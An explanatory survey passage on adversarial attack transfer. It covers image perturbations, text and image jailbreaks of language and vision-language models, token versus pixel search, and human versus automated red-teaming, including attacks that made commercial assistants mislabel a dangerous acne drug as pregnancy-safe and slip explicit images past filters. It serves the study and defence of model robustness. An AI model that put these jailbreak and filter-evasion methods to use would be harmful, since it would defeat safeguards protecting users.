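If networks trained on similar data learn many of the same brittle patterns, an attack built on one should often work on another. Researchers call this transfer. It matters most to an attacker who can't read the target model's weights. The attacker can instead compute gradients on a public model, called the surrogate, and send the finished input to the target. Papernot and colleagues described black-box attacks of this kind in 2016. Because such attacks are possible, a developer can't rely on secret weights for protection.

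Some attacks transfer much more reliably than others. Altered photographs that fool one image classifier often fool others, and similar photographs misled leading commercial assistants in 2026. Images designed to jailbreak a vision-language model have usually failed on models that the attacker didn't use to design the images, although very recent results complicate this.

### Degrees of transfer

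The usual measure is the fooling rate, which Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, define as

$$\text{fooling rate} = \frac{Q}{P}$$

Here $P$ is the number of altered images that fool the surrogate, and $Q$ is the number of those that also fool the target. If 900 images fool the surrogate and 450 of these fool the target, the fooling rate is 50%. Any wrong label counts in an untargeted attack, but in a targeted attack the target has to give the wrong label the attacker chose, which is harder to achieve. The untargeted definition ignores whether the target labelled the original photographs correctly, so a target that mislabels 5% of ordinary images would have a fooling rate of about 5% even without an attack.

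Attacks transfer most easily when the target differs from the surrogate only in its random starting weights. Crawford's group found that on CIFAR-10, nearly every successful attack at the usual bound of 8/255 also affects such a target. In Nakkiran's experiment, a new network even gave the attacker's chosen label to about half of the images made with ordinary PGD.

Attacks also transfer between models with larger differences. The target may have been trained on entirely different images from the surrogate, as in some of Szegedy's 2013 experiments, or have a different architecture. It can even perform a different task. An attacker can craft an image using a model that only matches pictures with captions, then use it against a chatbot, a search engine or a filter for explicit pictures.

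### Why attacks on pixels carry over

A short calculation shows how similar two models have to be. Let $g_s$ and $g_t$ be the gradients of the surrogate's loss and the target's loss with respect to the same pixels. An attacker limited to an l-2 change of size $\epsilon$ moves the image that distance along $g_s$. If the target's loss is roughly linear over this distance, it rises by

$$\epsilon\,\frac{g_t \cdot g_s}{\|g_s\|} = \epsilon\,\|g_t\|\cos\theta$$

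where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker who could read the target's own gradient would raise its loss by $\epsilon\,\|g_t\|$, so $\cos\theta$ is the share of the damage that transfers.

Two unrelated directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image are almost at right angles, with a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 0.018. If training raises the cosine to 0.2, the surrogate's attack does a fifth of the damage of a direct one, and about eleven times as much as a random change of the same size. A fifth is often enough, because Crawford's group found that an average l-2 change of 0.38 could alter the features that several ordinary CIFAR-10 networks share. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an l-2 norm of 1.74, so an attack of that size can lose nearly four-fifths of its effect and still work. At 1/255 there is no such margin, which would help explain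 why most of the group's attacks at that bound had little effect on other networks.

Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, summarise earlier work that reached similar conclusions. Demontis and colleagues (2018) related transfer to the size of the target's gradient, its alignment with the surrogate's gradient, and the variability of the surrogate's loss surface. Tramèr and colleagues (2017) found that transferable adversarial examples can fill a connected region spanning about 25 independent directions. Two models are more likely to share some of these directions when each has many.

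These accounts describe the geometry but don't explain why separately trained networks should have aligned gradients. The non-robust features explanation is that the networks have learned the same brittle patterns, so they respond to the same small changes.

According to Gu and colleagues, Dong and others found in 2019 that different models rely on different regions of an image. An attack can therefore overfit to its surrogate, much as a network can overfit to its training images. One remedy is to require that the perturbation still work after small random changes to the picture, such as resizing. Another, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2016, is to attack several surrogates at once.

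An invented example shows how much an ensemble of surrogates can help. Suppose each model's gradient is the sum of a shared part and a private part of equal size, and all these parts are at right angles to one another. One surrogate's gradient then has a cosine of 0.5 with the target's. Averaging the gradients of eight surrogates mostly cancels their private parts and raises the cosine to 0.67. With more surrogates, the cosine approaches a limit of about 0.71, because the target's private part remains unknown. If the gradients had no shared part, adding surrogates wouldn't help.

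### Misleading commercial assistants

A vision-language model usually receives an image through an encoder, a network that converts the image into vectors. The best-known public encoders are the CLIP models, which are trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used several of them as surrogates. They changed a photograph, usually by no more than 8/255 per value, so that the encoders gave it nearly the same vector as a different picture or a short phrase. They then tested the photograph on commercial models whose weights and architecture they did not know.

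The attack runs projected gradient descent (PGD) on an ensemble of surrogate models. Almost nothing about this method was new, and Zhang's group chose it deliberately to find out how little an attacker needs. The assistant still follows its rules and answers honestly, so the attack is not a jailbreak, but the answer is about something other than what the user sees. The group calls this "authority laundering" because a person who trusts the assistant will tend to trust its mistaken answer.

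In one test, they altered eight photographs of well-documented events, such as the Apollo 11 moon landing, toward the phrase "fake news" and asked each model five times whether the picture was real. In another, they altered photographs of ten public figures, each toward the other nine, and asked who the person was. They excluded GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 from that test because both models refuse to identify people in images.

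| Model | Called a real event fake | Failed to name the right person | Named the attacker's chosen person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 100.0% | 84.4% | 22.2% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 95.6% | 35.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 87.8% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | – | – |

The Gemini row combines two versions, an image-generating preview of Gemini 3 Pro in the first column of results and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the other two. Zhang and colleagues write that every model except Claude was fooled in most cases, but Qwen's figure was slightly under half. The differences between models are also rough because the test used only eight photographs. The identity test covers 90 altered images and gives a clearer result. Hiding a person's identity was much easier than making the model mistake them for a particular other person.

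The group also altered ten explicit photographs toward pictures of dolls and teddy bears, producing 100 versions. Two commercial services that detect explicit images flagged every original but passed the altered versions. Three image generators refused to redraw the originals as cartoons but accepted between 70% and 100% of the altered versions, depending on the generator and the kind of toy. The paper's headline range of 22% to 100% comes from this test and the identity test, neither of which included Claude.

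The resulting cartoons showed the original explicit content rather than toys. Zhang's group infer that the component that screens requests relies on the encoder's vector, while the one that generates images works more directly from the visible picture. If so, a perturbation can transfer to one component of a commercial system without affecting another.

Such errors could hurt someone. The researchers altered a photograph of an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects so that it resembled a prenatal supplement to the encoders. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, answered in all five trials that the pictured product was safe to take during pregnancy. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug and gave the correct warning. When the researchers altered a photograph of Donald Trump in the same way to resemble Elon Musk, Google's reverse image search returned results about Musk. An assistant that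 used the search to check the picture could therefore have the same error confirmed.

The researchers chose the images and targets by hand, and the attack did not always work. Pictures with prominent text were harder to attack, probably because the models read text well, and the drug packages required a bound of 32/255. On a screenshot of a news article, altering only the photograph failed on every model, and altering the whole screenshot failed when the question directed the model to the text. Some changes were visible at high resolution even at the smaller bounds. A long answer can also reveal the attack by naming something that isn't in the picture. However, an attacker can test many variants privately and publish only one that works, so the researchers regard their success rates as lower limits.

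### Text jailbreaks

Language models can all receive the same text, so an attacker can build a jailbreak on one and send it unchanged to another. Zou and colleagues (2023) searched automatically for strings that made open models comply with harmful requests, and reported that the same strings jailbroke commercial models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's Bard. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, put the resulting rise in harmful answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2 at about 24%, so the strings did transfer, but far from reliably.

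Researchers dispute how far such results generalise, and later papers on transfer cite Meade and colleagues (2024) as a contrast to Zou's findings. In Gupta's experiment, transfer depended heavily on the target. The researchers gave 16 open vision-language models text without images. They searched for a string that worked on two of the models, tried it on the other 14, and repeated this for several pairs. The same string could succeed on every request with one new model and on none with another. Strings seemed to transfer better to models built on the same family of language model as the pair used to find them, while sharing an image encoder with that pair made little or no difference.

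An average over many targets can therefore be a poor guide to any one of them. An attacker can't count on a single string transferring to a given target, but one who can try several may need only one that works. The models in this experiment were also small and open, so we can infer little from them about a commercial system that filters its inputs and outputs. A developer can easily block a gibberish string once it is public.

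Jailbreaks that use role-play or false pretexts may transfer for a different reason, because any model that understands the pretext may respond to it. When such a jailbreak works on two models, it may be because both developers left the same gap in safety training.

### Image jailbreaks that did not transfer

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open models and found that image jailbreaks almost never transferred between them. Earlier work had made transfer seem likely. By 2024, researchers knew that altered photographs transferred between classifiers and had evidence that text jailbreaks transferred between language models. They could also jailbreak a vision-language model through its image input when they had its weights.

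Most of these models have three parts: an image encoder, a language model, and a small network that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can use. The researchers adjusted an image until the model gave harmful and useful answers to many different requests. Claude 3 Opus then scored the answers of the attacked model and the other models.

One study built images to jailbreak 30 vision-language models, one model at a time. Each image jailbroke the model it was built on in fewer than 500 steps but did not transfer to any other, even one with the same encoder or language model. Whether the language model had received safety training made no difference either. The study then built one image for each of three ensembles of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its ensemble and none outside it. Attacking eight models at once took about as many steps as attacking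 one.

The researchers next looked for cases where transfer should be easy. They attacked one model, then tested the same attacks on close relatives that began training with the same weights. The scores below measure how harmful and useful the answers were.

| How the target differed from the attacked model | Target's score without the attack | Under the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | – | about 87.5% |
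| More training data | about 15% | 40–60% |
| Three passes through the training data instead of one | about 30% | about 40% |
| Connecting network trained alone at first | – | no transfer |

Two extra passes through the same data removed most of the effect. The last row is even more informative because both models started with the same encoder, language model and connecting network. Training the connecting network alone for a while gives it different starting weights for the main stage of training. Schaeffer and colleagues take this as strong evidence that how a model feeds images into its language model determines whether a jailbreak transfers.

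Ensembles did help when the surrogates were very similar to the target. With eight close relatives of the target as surrogates, the attack came close to the highest possible score, except when the researchers had first trained the target's connecting network on its own. This fits the invented ensemble example, in which averaging over surrogates helps only if they have something in common with the target.

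The group also conjecture that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. A string of 20 tokens can take roughly $10^{100}$ forms, by their estimate, whereas a picture of 512 by 512 pixels can take about $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$. The search can therefore find an image that exploits a separate quirk of each of eight models rather than a weakness they share. That would explain why eight models were as easy to attack as one. It can't be the whole explanation, because attacks on image classifiers transfer even though the attacker has plenty of freedom there too. A bound of 8/255 on an ImageNet photograph still permits about $10^{185{,}000}$ different images.

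Schaeffer's group did not rule out transferable image jailbreaks. They had limited computing power, used a fairly simple search, and had no precise definition of "highly similar" models.

### Shared inputs and private representations

Gupta and colleagues, some of whom had worked on that study, proposed as a general explanation that an attack on the input can transfer because models share their inputs. Models don't share their internal representations, the vectors through which they process those inputs, so an attack on a representation won't transfer unless the two models' representations line up.

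They prove a simple version with two models that give exactly the same answer to every input. The first model converts an input $x$ into a vector $\phi(x)$ with $H$ numbers and takes a weighted sum of them:

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

The other uses the same vector after an invertible linear transformation, written with a matrix $Q$, and adjusts its weights to compensate:

$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{T} w$$

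Its output is $\tilde f(x) = w^{T} Q\,Q^{-1}\phi(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, the same as before. Changing the input to $x+\delta$ therefore changes both models' outputs by the same amount, so the attack transfers perfectly.

Now suppose the attacker adds a vector $\delta$ to the representation instead. The first model's output changes by $w \cdot \delta$. The other model's output becomes

$$\tilde w \cdot \big(\tilde\phi(x) + \delta\big) = w \cdot \phi(x) + w \cdot (Q\delta)$$

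so it changes by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$. The damage is equal only if $w \cdot (Q\delta) = w \cdot \delta$, which a typical $Q$ won't satisfy.

To calculate how much damage usually transfers, Gupta's group take $Q$ to be a random rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The best attack of size $\epsilon$ on the first model points along its weights, $\delta = \epsilon\, w/\|w\|$. The ratio of the damage in the other model to the damage in the first is then

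$$R = \frac{w \cdot (Qw)}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and its rotated copy $Qw$. This is the same quantity as the share of damage that transfers between two classifiers with different gradients. Training on similar data can align the gradients of two classifiers with respect to pixels, but nothing in this model aligns the two representations.

The ratio is negative half the time, which means that the attack pushes the other model the opposite way. Its average is zero and its variance is $1/H$. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is

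$$\mathbb{E}\,|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With only two numbers in the representation, the exact average is 0.64, so much of the damage would transfer. With 4,096 numbers, a common size for a language model of seven or eight billion parameters, it is about 0.012. Strong transfer is much rarer than these averages suggest. For any threshold $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr\big(|R| \ge t\big) \le 2\,e^{-(H-1)t^2/2}$$

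Increasing the dimension from 1,024 to 4,096 halves the average size of $R$, from 0.025 to 0.012. The upper bound on the probability that at least a tenth of the damage transfers falls from about 1.2% to less than three in a billion. According to one of the paper's headings, the harm falls exponentially with dimension, but the paper's formulas show this only for the chance of strong transfer. The average harm falls as one over the square root of the dimension.

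The proof shows that two models can agree on every input and still have unrelated internal weaknesses. It assumes that the models compute the same function, so any attack on the inputs of one automatically works on the other. The proof therefore doesn't show that such attacks transfer between real models. Two separately trained networks agree on most ordinary photographs but may not agree on altered ones. Gupta's group acknowledge that real representations also differ by more than a rotation.

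### Testing the explanation

One of the paper's four settings is a proof, and the other three are experiments. In the image classifier experiment, the group trained ten CIFAR-10 networks with the same design but different random starting weights. They looked for a single perturbation that would make networks classify 20 pictures of one class as another chosen class, adding it either to the pixels or to the numbers at one of four layers inside the network. On new networks, the pixel attacks worked about as well as on the networks used to build them, or slightly worse. The layer attacks worked on the networks used to build them but rarely on new ones, except for some at the earliest layer, where the networks may not yet have diverged much. The bounds on perturbation size ran from 0.25 to 1.0, so this experiment isn't evidence about changes too small to see.

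For language models, they used a soft prompt, a series of 80 vectors that go straight into the model in place of the embeddings of real tokens, so no user could type one. They tested eight models, grouped by vector length so that a soft prompt built on one could run on the others in its group. Soft prompts that jailbroke the model they were built on mostly had no effect on the others. This makes sense because each model has its own table of embeddings. A word has much the same meaning in two models even though each looks up a different vector for it, but a vector taken from one model has no particular meaning in another. The attacks varied a lot from run to run, which the researchers say limits their conclusions.

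In the experiment with strings on 16 vision-language models, attacks on shared text transferred to at least some targets. Schaeffer's image jailbreaks had failed to transfer in the same family of models.

If the explanation is right, attacks on representations should transfer between models whose representations are similar. To test this, Gupta's group fine-tuned a Llama model with three billion parameters on three datasets and saved copies during training, which gave them 13 closely related models. At the same layer, the vectors of any two of these models pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models. Soft prompts now transferred consistently, and many worked as well on the other models as on the one they were optimized on.

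They also compared the models using centred kernel alignment, which measures how closely two models agree on which inputs are similar. Some pairs of independent models scored as high as 0.99 out of 1, although their vectors pointed in unrelated directions. The score doesn't change when one model's representation is rotated, so it can't detect the misalignment that matters in the proof. Cox and Bunzel recommend the same measure for choosing surrogates when testing a classifier against transferred image attacks. The two positions are compatible because a rotation inside the network doesn't affect an attack on the pixels.

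Some researchers argue that the representations of large models are converging as the models grow. Gupta's paper ends with the speculation that this might one day let a single attack on representations work on all these models. But if models converge only in which inputs they treat as similar, their vectors can still differ by a rotation, which Gupta proves is enough to stop transfer.

### Why one kind of image transfers and the other mostly does not

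On a simple reading of Gupta's theory, image jailbreaks should transfer as well as text ones, because an image is an input and every vision-language model receives the same pixels. The group answers that, for the language model, images behave like attacks on a representation. The language model learned from text, whereas an image reaches it as vectors from a connecting network that differs from one system to the next. Their measurements partly support this, since no two of the models they compared represented the same pictures in similar ways at the output of the connecting network.

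Yet Zhang's altered photographs also pass through an encoder and into a language model, and they fooled systems from several companies. The most likely reason for the difference is the attacker's goal. To make a model identify a picture as a toy, an attacker only has to give the picture the features that encoders use to recognise toys, and encoders trained on similar pictures share many of these. Each developer has already trained the rest of the system to pass the encoder's output to the language model, so the attacker doesn't need to know what form each system uses.

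An image jailbreak has to make the language model stop refusing requests, but no ordinary picture means "comply with every request". The search for a jailbreak may therefore exploit a quirk in how one connecting network feeds one language model. Schaeffer's results fit this explanation well, since changing the connecting network's initialization stopped transfer between models that were otherwise alike. Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish image jailbreaks, which transfer unreliably, from images that cause misrecognition, which transfer because they target features shared across architectures.

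Gupta's group added noise to an image's vectors just after the connecting network, and the resulting jailbreaks transferred to other models, even though the models' vectors for ordinary pictures were dissimilar at that point. They suggest that the language models were similar enough for the noise to have the same effect. This is further evidence that the connecting network blocks transfer, but it also means that the group's measure of similarity doesn't reliably predict when an attack will transfer. Rando and others (2024) found that image jailbreaks transferred poorly between versions of Chameleon, a model that processes images and text together from the start, so a connecting network can't be the only obstacle.

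The difficulty of the task may also matter. Schaeffer's images had to make models answer any harmful request, and Gupta's group point out that several image attacks that did transfer had easier goals, such as making a model generally more toxic or making it give one chosen response. They can't yet tell which of these differences matters most. A direct test would run a misrecognition attack and a jailbreak with the same surrogates, targets and perturbation bound.

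The failures may also be due more to the methods of 2024 than to a lasting property of the models. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports image jailbreaks that transferred to other models, with average success rates of 70% to 79% on two open models and 42% to 47% on two commercial ones. Its method also learns from the target models' responses, but an existing method, which the paper describes without mentioning such feedback, averaged 66% to 75% on the same open models, so the feedback can't account for all of the transfer. The preprint gives October 20, 2026 as the end date of its experiments, after its own release, so its figures need independent confirmation. If they hold up, developers can't rely on image jailbreaks failing to transfer.

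## Searching for attacks over pixels and over tokens

Attacks are much easier to find by searching over pixels than over words. Projected gradient descent (PGD) usually succeeds against an undefended image classifier within a few dozen steps. No search over text is as dependable, even with full access to a model's weights, and as late as 2025 people writing prompts by hand were still outperforming automated searches.

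### What a small step buys

PGD relies on each small step leaving a valid picture and changing the loss by about as much as the gradient predicted. Image files store only whole numbers, but an attacker can search as if pixel values were continuous and round them at the end. Rounding moves each value by at most half a brightness level, which is small compared with a bound of eight levels.

Tokens offer neither advantage. Since the vectors between embeddings generally match no token, the attacker has to replace each token whole. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at one position, replacing token $a$ with token $b$ changes the loss by roughly

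$$\Delta L \approx g \cdot (e_b - e_a)$$

where $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the two embeddings. This estimate is cheap. A string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allows two million single replacements, and one gradient computation gives an estimate for all of them. However, the gradient describes the loss very close to $e_a$, and $e_b$ is usually not close.

Suppose, as an invented example, that moving a fraction $t$ of the way from one token's embedding to another's changes the loss by $2t - 3t^2$. The gradient at $t = 0$ predicts that the loss will rise, but swapping the tokens completely, at $t = 1$, lowers it by 1. Real searches over tokens can run into the same problem.

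| Share of the distance moved | Change the gradient predicts | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +0.02 | +0.0197 |
| 0.33 | +0.67 | +0.33 |
| 1 | +2 | −1 |

An attacker who could take small steps would stop a third of the way to the replacement token, where the loss is highest. No token exists at that point, so the text attacker has to go the whole distance, and the replacement that was predicted to raise the loss by 2 lowers it by 1.

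Text attackers therefore use the gradient to shortlist token changes, then run the model to test them. The best-known method, by Zou and colleagues, queries the model 512 times at each of 500 steps to find a string of 20 tokens, a total of 256,000 queries. Mądry's hardest test on CIFAR-10 took 20 steps. The two tasks are too different for the ratio to mean much, but the figures show how much trial and error is needed to make up for a poor gradient. Rando and colleagues describe such searches as close to random.

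### Counting the choices

The number of inputs an attacker can choose from is easiest to compare in bits, where one bit is a single yes-or-no choice. For a CIFAR-10 image under a bound of 8/255, with up to 17 levels per value, and for a string of 20 tokens, the totals are

$$3072 \times \log_2 17 \approx 12{,}600 \text{ bits} \qquad\qquad 20 \times \log_2 100{,}000 \approx 330 \text{ bits}$$

The image attacker can set about 38 times as many bits as the text attacker. The larger set of possible inputs is more likely to include one that works, and one that meets several requirements at once, such as a single picture that jailbreaks eight models.

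Text attackers still have plenty of options, since even 330 bits allow far more strings than anyone could ever try. The count also doesn't measure how many of the options work or how easily an attacker can find one that does. Extra pixels hardly slow the image attacker down, because the gradient gives a direction for changing all of them at once.

The 330-bit figure also depends on the 20-token limit, which a jailbreaker can ignore. About 760 tokens hold as many bits as the small bounded image, and chatbots accept much longer messages. If the number of choices were all that mattered, a 760-token prompt would be as easy to optimise as that image.

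### Text attacks before chatbots

Researchers attacked text models well before they jailbroke chatbots. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), Jia and Liang tested systems that answer questions about a paragraph from Wikipedia. Changing one word can change a paragraph's meaning, so they left the original text alone and added a sentence at the end that resembled the question but didn't answer it. Across 16 systems, the average score for word overlap with the correct answer fell from 75% to 36%. When a program instead added ten words of gibberish, chosen by trial and error without gradients, the average for four systems fell to 7%.

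Jia and Liang argued that these reading systems responded too little to changes in meaning, treating a sentence about the wrong person or year as if it answered the question. Image classifiers have the opposite weakness, since they are too sensitive to changes that don't matter.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) returned to using the gradient, this time to estimate the effect of every possible one-character change. The attack succeeded 98% of the time against a network that read news stories character by character and sorted them into four topics, while changing no more than a tenth of the characters. People could still read the stories almost as well as before.

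The same method did poorly when it had to replace whole words in film reviews. Ebrahimi's group required each new word to be the same part of speech as the old one and close to it in meaning, and found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the reviews the network classified correctly. They argued that changing letters worked better because a network that reads letters produces a vector for any string, including misspellings, so its vectors lie close together and a small change can move one word next to another. The strict rules about meaning must also account for much of the difference, and a jailbreaker doesn't have to follow them.

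### One language model, two ways in

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) made the most direct comparison of the two kinds of search in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* They attacked chatbots through text, then vision-language models through images, each time trying to make the model produce a toxic phrase.

In the text tests, the attacker could choose up to 30 tokens in the user's message, before or after an ordinary question. The chat software then added the fixed marker that opens the model's turn, so the attacker never controlled the last tokens before the reply. An attack succeeded if a chosen toxic phrase of one to three tokens appeared in the reply. Carlini's group used two published optimisers, ARCA and GBDA, on three models. GPT-2 had neither chat nor safety training, LLaMA could chat but had no safety training, and Vicuna was a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to avoid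 toxic replies.

| Model | ARCA, before the question | ARCA, after | GBDA, before | GBDA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

Vicuna's row could mean that safety training had made the model robust, or that the optimisers were too weak to find attacks that existed. To tell which was true, the researchers needed cases where they knew an attack existed.

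The researchers built the test cases with GPT-2, which needs so little compute that they could run it a huge number of times. They took short passages from Wikipedia after which GPT-2 nearly always predicts the same token, as it predicts "Obama" after "Barack". They then tried up to a million different strings in front of each passage to find the rare ones that changed the prediction. If the string had opened a bracket, for example, GPT-2 might close the bracket instead. They gave the optimiser one of these rare tokens, with a probability of about one in a million, as its target. The optimiser could set as many tokens as the brute-force search had used (2, 5, 10 or 20), so at least one solution always existed.

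ARCA solved 11.1% of these cases and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to set, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. ARCA still failed most of the time with up to 200 tokens, which suggests that a shortage of choices was not its main problem. The test shows that Vicuna's good result was weak evidence of robustness, but it doesn't show how often an optimiser misses a real jailbreak, because the targets were harmless, deliberately rare and all from one old model.

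For images, Carlini's group ran PGD on three open systems, one of them in two versions. They started each attack from an image of random noise, set no effective limit on the change, and allowed up to 500 steps to make the reply begin with the toxic phrase. They targeted the beginning because they had found that once a reply starts with harmful text, the model usually continues that way. Every attack succeeded. The average l-2 change ranged from 0.86 for LLaVA to 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter. On average, the other systems needed changes three to five times as large as LLaVA did, although the researchers describe LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable.

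Mini GPT-4, one of these systems, used Vicuna as its language model, with the weights unchanged. Text optimisers made Vicuna produce a toxic phrase at most 8% of the time, while adversarial images did so every time.

Image attacks had far more room to search than text attacks. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 1.2 million bits when the attacker can set all of it, while 30 tokens hold fewer than 500. A picture also reaches the language model as vectors that may match no possible text, so a successful image doesn't prove that a written prompt with the same effect exists. The GPT-2 cases remove this doubt because the solutions there were made of tokens, and the optimisers still missed most of them.

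### What became of the conjecture

Carlini's group conjectured that a better text optimiser might make safety-trained models produce harmful output. Zou and colleagues confirmed the conjecture, as worded, by building such an optimiser the same year. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) describes their method as a combination of greedy search and gradients.

Carlini and his co-authors had also suggested that text attacks might one day give attackers as much control as image attacks do, but that has not happened. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) still called gradient attacks on text unreliable and recommended methods that work on the wording directly. In these methods, a language model proposes attacks and revises them using a score of how close each came to working. In one version, training also updates the proposing model's weights. These attacks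 succeeded against most of the defences Nasr's group tested them on, but the researchers consider them less reliable than PGD is on images.

Much of the progress on text attacks has therefore come from abandoning searches that make one small change at a time. A language model can rewrite every token of a prompt at once and still produce a sentence that makes sense, which is rarely possible when swapping tokens one by one.

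### Control per bit

Fort's comparison of replacing tokens with altering their embeddings helps to separate the number of choices from the difficulty of searching them. His measure, attack resistance, is the number of bits an attacker must control in the input to dictate one bit of the output:

$$\chi = \frac{d\,p}{\kappa \log_2 V}$$

Each embedding has $d$ numbers of $p$ bits each, and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens. The attack multiplier $\kappa$ is the number of output tokens the attacker can dictate per attacked input position, succeeding half the time.

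The smallest Pythia model he tested, with 70 million parameters, has embeddings of 512 numbers at 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits per position. An attacker who controlled one position could dictate 24.2 output tokens, or 378 bits, so the resistance was 21.7 input bits per output bit. An attacker who replaced tokens could dictate 0.12 of an output token per input token, a resistance of 8.3 input tokens per output token.

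Per bit, text gave the attacker more control than embeddings did. Fort reports the gap as a factor of two in his introduction and 2.6 in his table. He finds this difference unsurprising because the model was trained on tokens and never saw arbitrary vectors. He also suspects that the model doesn't use all 16 bits of each number in an embedding. If only about six had any effect, text and embeddings would give the attacker equal control per effective bit.

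In this experiment, Fort searched without a gradient, trying every token in the vocabulary at each position in turn. This takes about 50,000 runs per position and is practical only because the model is tiny. His result suggests that text is hard to attack because it holds few bits and takes a lot of computation to search, not because each bit has less effect.

Across five Pythia models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters, resistance to attacks on embeddings stayed between 15 and 25. Two Microsoft models had values of 27 and 49, so resistance varies between model families. In the smallest Pythia model, the attack weakened only when more than 100 tokens separated it from the output. Even at a distance of 2,000 tokens, an attack on one position could still control about eight tokens.

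All of Fort's targets were random tokens, so these figures don't measure how hard it is to overcome a refusal. At 0.12 output tokens per input token, changing 20 input tokens would control only two or three exact output tokens. That can be enough for a jailbreak, because a model made to produce the first few words of a harmful reply often completes it.

### Whether text is easier to defend

Fort calls tokenisation a powerful defence in its own way, because it removes most of what an attacker could otherwise control. Someone with only a text box can't send a vector, and vectors built on one model rarely work on another.

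After Nicholas Carlini gave a talk called *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Adam Gleave asked him whether text would be easier to defend than images. Carlini said it might be, since an image can have a million continuous values and a prompt perhaps a thousand words. But he worried that nobody would be able to tell. He could find out within two days whether a new defence for image classifiers worked, and he didn't think anyone could do that for a language model.

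In the talk, he compared this with ordinary software. A compiled program has no gradient to follow to its bugs, so people have to find them one by one. He had been surprised to learn that an image classifier's failures could be found automatically, with the same gradient descent that trains it. With language models, researchers are back to finding failures one by one, as software testers do.

### People against programs

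Human attackers did better than automated ones in two large comparisons, though neither comparison was entirely fair. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) compared hired human experts with six automated attacks, using 240 harmful requests and four defences. The experts succeeded markedly more often against every defence. Some of their advantage may have come from being able to build up an attack over a whole conversation, which few automated attacks of the time attempted.

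Nasr's group ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the people collectively succeeded every time. "Collectively" matters a great deal here. If each of 500 people had an independent 1% chance of breaking a given scenario, the chance that at least one would manage it is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%$$

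The result therefore doesn't show that a typical participant was better than the program. But the collective figure matters more to the developer of a deployed system, because one successful attacker can tell everyone else how to do it.

By 2026 it was no longer clear that people were better than programs at attacking language models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other language models while those models trained to resist it. The paper compares it with people at indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in something a model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page or an email. The test used scenarios from a competition held in late 2025, which were not used to train GPT-Red. Wallace's group removed the attacks people had written and had programs write new ones against GPT-5.1.

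An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human attackers when it wrote one attack without being able to test it, and better when it could test its drafts on the target. GPT-Red did best, beating the human attackers by a wide margin.

This is good evidence that programs can now beat people at some attacks on text, but OpenAI ran the test on its own model. GPT-Red had also trained against a range of earlier OpenAI models, which may have helped it against this one. People had devised the scenarios, and Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

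The comparison also leaves out jailbreaks, although GPT-Red trained on those too. A trained attacker learns from a reward, so it needs a reliable signal of success. For some injection attacks, a program can provide that signal by checking whether the model revealed a secret number. For jailbreaks, Wallace's group had to use a rubric that scored how close each reply came to the most harmful answer possible. An attacker trained this way may learn to raise its score without getting more harmful answers, so the result on prompt injection may not hold for jailbreaks.

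### The price of relying on people

On images, PGD takes little compute, anyone can repeat it, and its runs tend to agree, so there is some reason to hope that the upper limit it gives on robustness is close to the true value. In Nasr's comparison of attacks on language models, the automated search failed to break the defences in 31% of cases, but people broke them in all of those cases, so a developer who relied on the search would have overestimated robustness.

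Hiring people to write attacks narrows the gap but makes the measurement expensive and hard to repeat. The result depends on who takes part, how long they try and how much they know about the system. If the next model does better against a different group, it is unclear whether the model is more robust or the attackers were weaker.

Replaying saved human attacks that succeeded doesn't solve this. When Wallace's group replayed the ones from the 2025 competition on GPT-5.6, none worked, though the automatic grading wrongly counted one as a success. But people had written those attacks for other models, and someone attacking GPT-5.6 afresh would try something else.

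GPT-Red is a trained attacker, so it can repeat the full search for attacks on every new model. This makes it useful for measurement even if the best human attackers can still outperform it. OpenAI trained it with roughly as much computation as it uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model, so most outside researchers don't have the computing resources to train a comparable attacker.

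## Testing defences against attackers who know them

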